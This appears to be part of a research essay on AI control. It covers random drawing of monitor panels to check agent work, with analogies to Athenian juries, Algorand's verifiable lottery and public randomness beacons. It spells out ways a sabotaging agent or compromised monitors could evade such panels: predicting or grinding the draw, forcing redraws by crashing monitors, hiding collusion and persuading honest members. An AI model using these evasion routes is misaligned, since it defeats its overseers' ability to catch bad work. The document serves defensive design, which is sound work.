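If models resemble one another too closely, an operator could pair them with something other than a model, most obviously people. On all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's graded datasets, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On one set of learners' essays, people put 36% of the marks in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three language models put no more than about 4% there. One person on that panel would have noticed that all the models marked severely. But people aren't always more accurate. On a set of long answers to everyday questions, the judges matched the consensus of the human raters more often than individual raters did.

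People can review only some cases, and they usually review those where monitors disagree, which misses any mistake the monitors share. Gorbett and colleagues also took the claims that both probes had accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. Of the tenth closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims both probes accepted. Reviewers who also read the claims closest to rejection would find shared errors at more than twice the rate they would by checking jointly accepted claims at random.

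The evidence is mixed on whether tests catch shared mistakes. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a 1988 study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight versions of one program. Extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made those versions fail together. Knight and Leveson suspect that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs. Tests that a language model writes for another model's work could have the same weakness. In both missile experiments, however, testing with a million random inputs and a trusted reference program easily exposed the shared mistakes. Tests seem to add most when neither the inputs nor the correct answers come from the same kind of person or model that did the work.

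Formal checks go furthest in that direction, because persuasive arguments and reassuring transcripts don't affect a proof checker's result. But it checks only what someone has written down, which can be wrong or unclear. Ron and colleagues traced some of their agents' shared failures to a passage about angles in the specification that could be read two ways. A check based on the wrong reading would have approved every program based on the same reading.

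None of these studies made the direct comparison for AI monitors, which would pair a model with a person, a test or a formal check and count the bad work that got past both. Knight and Leveson complained of a similar gap in their field, where hardly anyone had compared voting with spending the same money on better testing or formal verification. They also noted that hardware engineers work out how the parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make their designs different. For a panel of monitors, that could mean giving one member the transcript, another the agent's activations and a third the state of the files afterwards, so that a misleading transcript can't deceive all three.

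## Who runs the lottery, and what members learn before they vote

The panel sizes so far also assume a fair draw that nobody can steer or predict. Steering does the most damage, because someone who can choose the panel will fill it with compromised monitors, and then only a panel of at least 2K + 1 seats is safe.

If the draw is fair and the panels are large enough to meet the operator's failure allowance, an agent that knows each panel in advance poses no extra risk of capture, because the union bound covers every panel in the deployment. Advance knowledge does add risk when panels are smaller. In the pool of twenty, for example, compromised members capture 8.8% of panels of three, and an agent that knows its panel can save its sabotage for one of those. With panels of any size, the agent can also aim its work at the known weaknesses of the members drawn, or try to corrupt them before they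 vote.

### How Athens timed the draw

Athenian litigants had the same opportunity with juries. Each year the city drew a pool of 6,000 citizens by lot. *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury* (Lanni, 2026) reports that private cases typically went to juries of 201 and public cases to juries of 501, with up to 2,501 jurors for important political trials.

Large juries and a yearly lottery did not stop bribery. *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria* argues that jurors in the late fifth century BC served in one court for a long time, so a briber knew where to find them. The general Anytus escaped conviction in 409 BC by bribing his jury. Some jurors later got hold of several identity tags, which improved their chances of joining a case where someone was offering money.

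By about 330 BC the Athenians had moved the decisive draws to the day of the trial. The fullest account is the *Constitution of the Athenians*, traditionally credited to Aristotle:

1. Jurors dropped their identity tickets into chests at the entrance for their tribe.
2. An official drew one man from each chest to hang up the tickets. A permanent ticket-hanger might have tampered with the results.
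3. The tickets went into rows of slots on a *kleroterion*, a stone allotment machine. As Demont (2010), in *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*, explains, black and white dice came out of a tube one by one, and the colour of each die decided whether a whole row of men would serve.
4. Each man selected drew a lettered counter that assigned him to a court. He also received a staff in that court's colour, so he couldn't slip into another one.
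5. Once the courts were full, a further draw assigned the presiding magistrates to them.
6. In each court, the magistrate drew lots among the jurors to choose a timekeeper and four vote counters.

If a litigant knew who was on his jury of 501, he had to bribe 251 of them to be sure of a majority. If he instead bribed 251 men before the draw, on a day when the courts needed 2,000 jurors, only about 63 of them would end up on his jury. He also couldn't check how they voted, because each juror hid his ballot in his hand.

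*Life, Death and Litigation in the Athenian Agora* says that selection by lot, large juries and the random assignment of cases ruled out bribery altogether. That is probably too strong. The earlier system already had large juries and a yearly lot, so the important addition seems to have been assigning jurors to courts late.

### Algorand's lottery, step by step

Athens relied on officials and a crowd of witnesses. Algorand has neither, so each user's computer has to run its own part of the lottery and prove the result to strangers, using a *verifiable random function* (VRF). *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, defines a VRF as a hash (a scrambled number computed from some input) that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone with the matching public key can check.

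One standard version uses points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result.

1. The key holder picks a secret number x and publishes Y = xB, where B is a point that everyone knows.
2. To enter a draw, it turns the public input into a point H and computes Γ = xH. A hash of Γ is its lottery number.
3. To prove that Γ and Y contain the same x, it picks a random number k and hashes Y, H, Γ, kB and kH together to get a number c. It publishes Γ, c and s = k + cx.
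4. A checker computes sB − cY, which equals kB, and sH − cΓ, which equals kH, because the terms in x cancel. If hashing them with Y, H and Γ gives c again, the proof is valid.

Y determines x, so each key has only one valid lottery number for each input. A user who dislikes its number can't produce another.

Gilad and colleagues build the rest of the lottery around this function:

- **Keys before the seed.** Users register their keys well before the network settles on the *seed*, the public random number for a draw. Otherwise someone who knew the seed could generate new keys until one of them won.
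- **A public seed.** The user who proposes a block computes the next seed by applying its VRF to the previous seed and the round number. If the block has no valid seed, everyone hashes the old one instead.
- **Private self-selection.** Each user applies its own VRF to the seed and a label for the committee. No one else can tell who has won.
- **Seats in proportion to money.** The user scales its hash to a number between 0 and 1 and looks up its seats in a binomial distribution. With 0.1% of the money and an expected committee of 2,000, it gets two seats on average. It would get none if its number were below about 0.135, and one if it were between 0.135 and 0.406.
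- **A single message.** A winner sends its vote together with its proof, and other users check both.
- **A new committee at each step.** By the time an attacker sees who the members are, they have already voted.

Splitting an account doesn't change its owner's distribution of seats, because binomial counts with the same chance per coin add up to another binomial count. In Algorand's published security model, users also sign with a key that lasts one round and then delete it, so an attacker who breaks in afterwards can't make them vote again.

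The seed is the weakest part of the design. In Algorand's original lottery for choosing each round's leader, the lowest number wins and becomes the next seed. A user who holds several of the lowest numbers can publish whichever gives them the best chance of winning the next round.

In *Computing Optimal Manipulations in Cryptographic Self-Selection Proof-of-Stake Protocols* (2024), Ferreira, Ganesh and colleagues calculated how much a user could gain from this. A user with 10% of the money can lead at most 10.15% of rounds, even if it sees everyone else's numbers first. A user with 20% can lead at least 20.68%. If a similar bias raised the compromised share of panel seats from 20% to 20.68%, the general formula would give 89 seats instead of 83 for a million tasks. According to *Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (2024), any such gain leaves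 a trace in the public record of winning numbers if the manipulator has less than about 38% of the money.

### What an operator with one trusted server still needs

An operator that runs all its monitors from one server can drop much of this machinery.

| Part of Algorand's lottery | With one trusted server |
|---|---|
| Seed that nobody controls | Still needed |
| Keys fixed before the seed | Fix the list of monitors, with their versions and prompts, before the seed |
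| Private self-selection | The server draws the panel and keeps it secret |
| Published proof | A log from which an auditor can repeat the draw |
| Weight by money | Equal weight for each base model, however many copies are running |
| New committee at each step | A new draw for each task |

Trusting the server is a strong assumption. If agents write the company's code, one of them may be able to reach the server. An attacker who can choose the seed can try many and keep the one that gives the panel it likes best. Trying a million seeds per task has the same effect on the bound as multiplying T by a million, which raises the required panel from 83 seats to 145 at f = 0.2. But an attacker can try more seeds with almost no effort, so it is much better to prevent anyone from choosing the seed than to enlarge the panel.

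The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, draws ten voting members of its nominations committee each year from around 100 volunteers. A single administrator runs the draw. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes the procedure. The administrator publishes a numbered list of volunteers, an exact formula and the future events that will supply the randomness, such as a government lottery. Once the results are out, anyone can repeat the calculation.

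Eastlake insists that the administrator never change the list after publishing it. Deleting one name would renumber the others and could change every selection. If the draw picks someone ineligible, the administrator skips that person and takes the next one drawn. An operator should treat a retired monitor the same way.

A government lottery is too slow for thousands of tasks a day, but an operator could use a public randomness beacon, which publishes new random numbers on a schedule. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) requires a beacon's outputs to be unique, unpredictable before a set time and publicly checkable afterwards. The paper rejects Ethereum's built-in source because the last contributors can bias it. One beacon output can serve many tasks if the server hashes it with each task's number.

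The monitors should not supply the randomness. In a *commit-reveal* scheme, each participant submits a sealed number, and the scheme combines the numbers once everyone has opened theirs. The last participant to open can work out the result beforehand and refuse to open, as Lee and Gee (2025) describe in *Commit-Reveal²*. Suppose the server leaves out any number that stays sealed, and the four compromised members of the pool of twenty open last. They can choose among 16 results, and there is a 77% chance that at least one gives them a captured panel of three. Lee and Gee randomise the order of opening, which makes this harder. But *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026) notes that if all the participants are corrupt, they can choose the output.

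### Work first, then the panel, then the votes

The agent should submit its work before the random number exists. The server stores the work with a task number, after which the agent can't change it. The server then uses the next beacon output to draw the panel.

The seed also shouldn't depend on anything the agent writes. If the server computed the panel from a hash of the work and information the agent already had, the agent could keep changing a comment in its code and recomputing the panel until it got one it wanted. For panels of three from the pool of twenty, this would take about 11 versions on average.

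Members should not know who else is on the panel until all the votes are in. A compromised monitor that knew its colleagues could keep a clean record by voting honestly whenever sound members were in the majority, and pass bad work only when compromised members were. Without that knowledge, it has to guess whether others will vote with it. On a panel of three from the pool of twenty, a compromised member has only a 30% chance of having a compromised colleague. If it votes to pass obviously bad work, it will usually be alone, and the operator will have a suspicious vote on record.

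The Athenians hid each man's vote from everyone, but an operator needs to know how each monitor voted to find the compromised ones. It should hide votes only from other monitors and from agents, which still stops colluding monitors from checking whether their partners kept a bargain. After the verdict, the operator can give auditors the seed and the panel's membership, but telling an agent which monitors flagged it would help the agent learn to get past them.

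### The cost of redraws

Monitors sometimes flag good work, so an operator may want to give rejected work another chance. If the operator allows up to ten fresh panels per task, the number of draws, and therefore T in the formula, can be ten times as large. At f = 0.2 this adds about 10 seats, raising the panel size for a million tasks from 83 to 93. At f = 0.4 it adds about 113 seats.

An agent that can redraw the panel without limit will eventually get a captured one, if the pool has enough compromised monitors to capture a panel of that size. With four compromised monitors in the pool of twenty, the agent would need about 31 tries on average to get a captured panel of five and about 138 to get a captured panel of seven, but it would never get a captured panel of nine. For an 83-seat panel from a large pool with 20% compromised, it would need about two billion tries.

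Honest mistakes make redraws more dangerous. In the pool of twenty, with sound monitors that catch 80% of bad work, a panel of three passes about 29% of it. With ten independent tries, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. The tries wouldn't be fully independent, since monitors tend to make the same mistakes, but an agent that revises its work between tries would make them more so.

Adding new votes to the old ones is much safer than replacing them. Suppose a panel of three flags bad work by two votes to one, and the agent may then call extra monitors one at a time until the votes to pass are ahead. Let r be the chance that the votes to pass ever gain one on the votes to flag. If the next vote is to pass, they have gained one immediately. If it is to flag, they must gain two, so

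**r = f + (1 − f)r².**

For f below one half, the solution is r = f/(1 − f), which is 1/4 at f = 0.2. The agent needs to gain two votes to get ahead, so its chance is r² = 1/16, or about 6%, even with unlimited extra monitors. If sound monitors also miss 20% of bad work independently, the chance rises to 32%. If each attempt drew a fresh panel, the agent would be certain to succeed eventually.

A single appeal to the whole pool would also work when the pool is small. Bad work would need 11 of the 20 votes, so even with all four compromised members voting for it, seven sound members would have to wrongly approve it. These rules suit work that the agent resubmits unchanged. Revised work needs a new reading, so the operator should limit the number of revisions and have someone investigate repeated flags.

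An agent may be able to get a redraw without permission by making the check fail, for example with a transcript that causes certain monitors to crash or run out of time. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) describes a similar attack, *selective abort*, in which whoever computes the random number discards results they don't like and forces another run. The operator can safely replace a monitor that was already offline when the work arrived. If a monitor fails while reading, it is safer to count its missing vote as a flag, although this lets a compromised monitor block good work by staying silent.

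### Whether members should confer

Athenian jurors voted without formal discussion, though Lanni notes that they often shouted at the speakers. Discussion among monitors could help when a correct member would otherwise be outvoted, as often happened on Kohli's panel. If a lone dissenter could point to the line that deletes the backup, the other monitors might change their votes.

But groups of language models may not be good at reaching agreement. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group a starting number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a reason, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A group succeeded if all its honest agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it. No agent had any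 reason to prefer one number to another.

Even with no adversaries, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of sixteen. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Warning the larger model that adversaries might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four adversarial agents to eight honest ones. Even a single adversary made the success rate collapse. Most failed groups ran out of time, and few settled on a bad number.

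That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the adversaries were instructed only to prevent agreement, not to promote a particular number, whereas a compromised monitor would push for a particular verdict. The stopping rule also made delay easy, because with four adversaries among twelve agents, every honest agent had to vote to stop. The models are small, come from one family and are well behind current ones, so stronger models might agree much more often.

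The experiment is a good reason not to require monitors to reach a consensus. A majority vote always produces a verdict, even when members disagree. Whether discussion improves that verdict depends partly on who is more persuasive. Berdoz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wolf and others in which one deceptive agent wiped out the gains that a group of models made by building on one another's answers.

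Discussion can also undo the protection that comes from panel size. Four compromised members in a pool of twenty can't capture a panel of nine if everyone votes independently. But if each compromised member can talk one sound colleague into passing bad work, three of them control six of the nine votes, and 21.7% of panels have at least three. The panel would then need 17 seats to be safe. Messages between members would also help compromised monitors recognise one another, which secret membership is meant to prevent.

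An operator could get some of the benefit at a lower risk by having members vote separately first, recording those votes, and then showing every member the evidence behind each flag, without names or vote counts. Members could then change a pass to a flag but never a flag to a pass, so compromised members could not talk anyone out of a flag. They could still persuade sound members to flag good work, so the operator would have to check whether the second vote caught enough extra sabotage to justify the false alarms.
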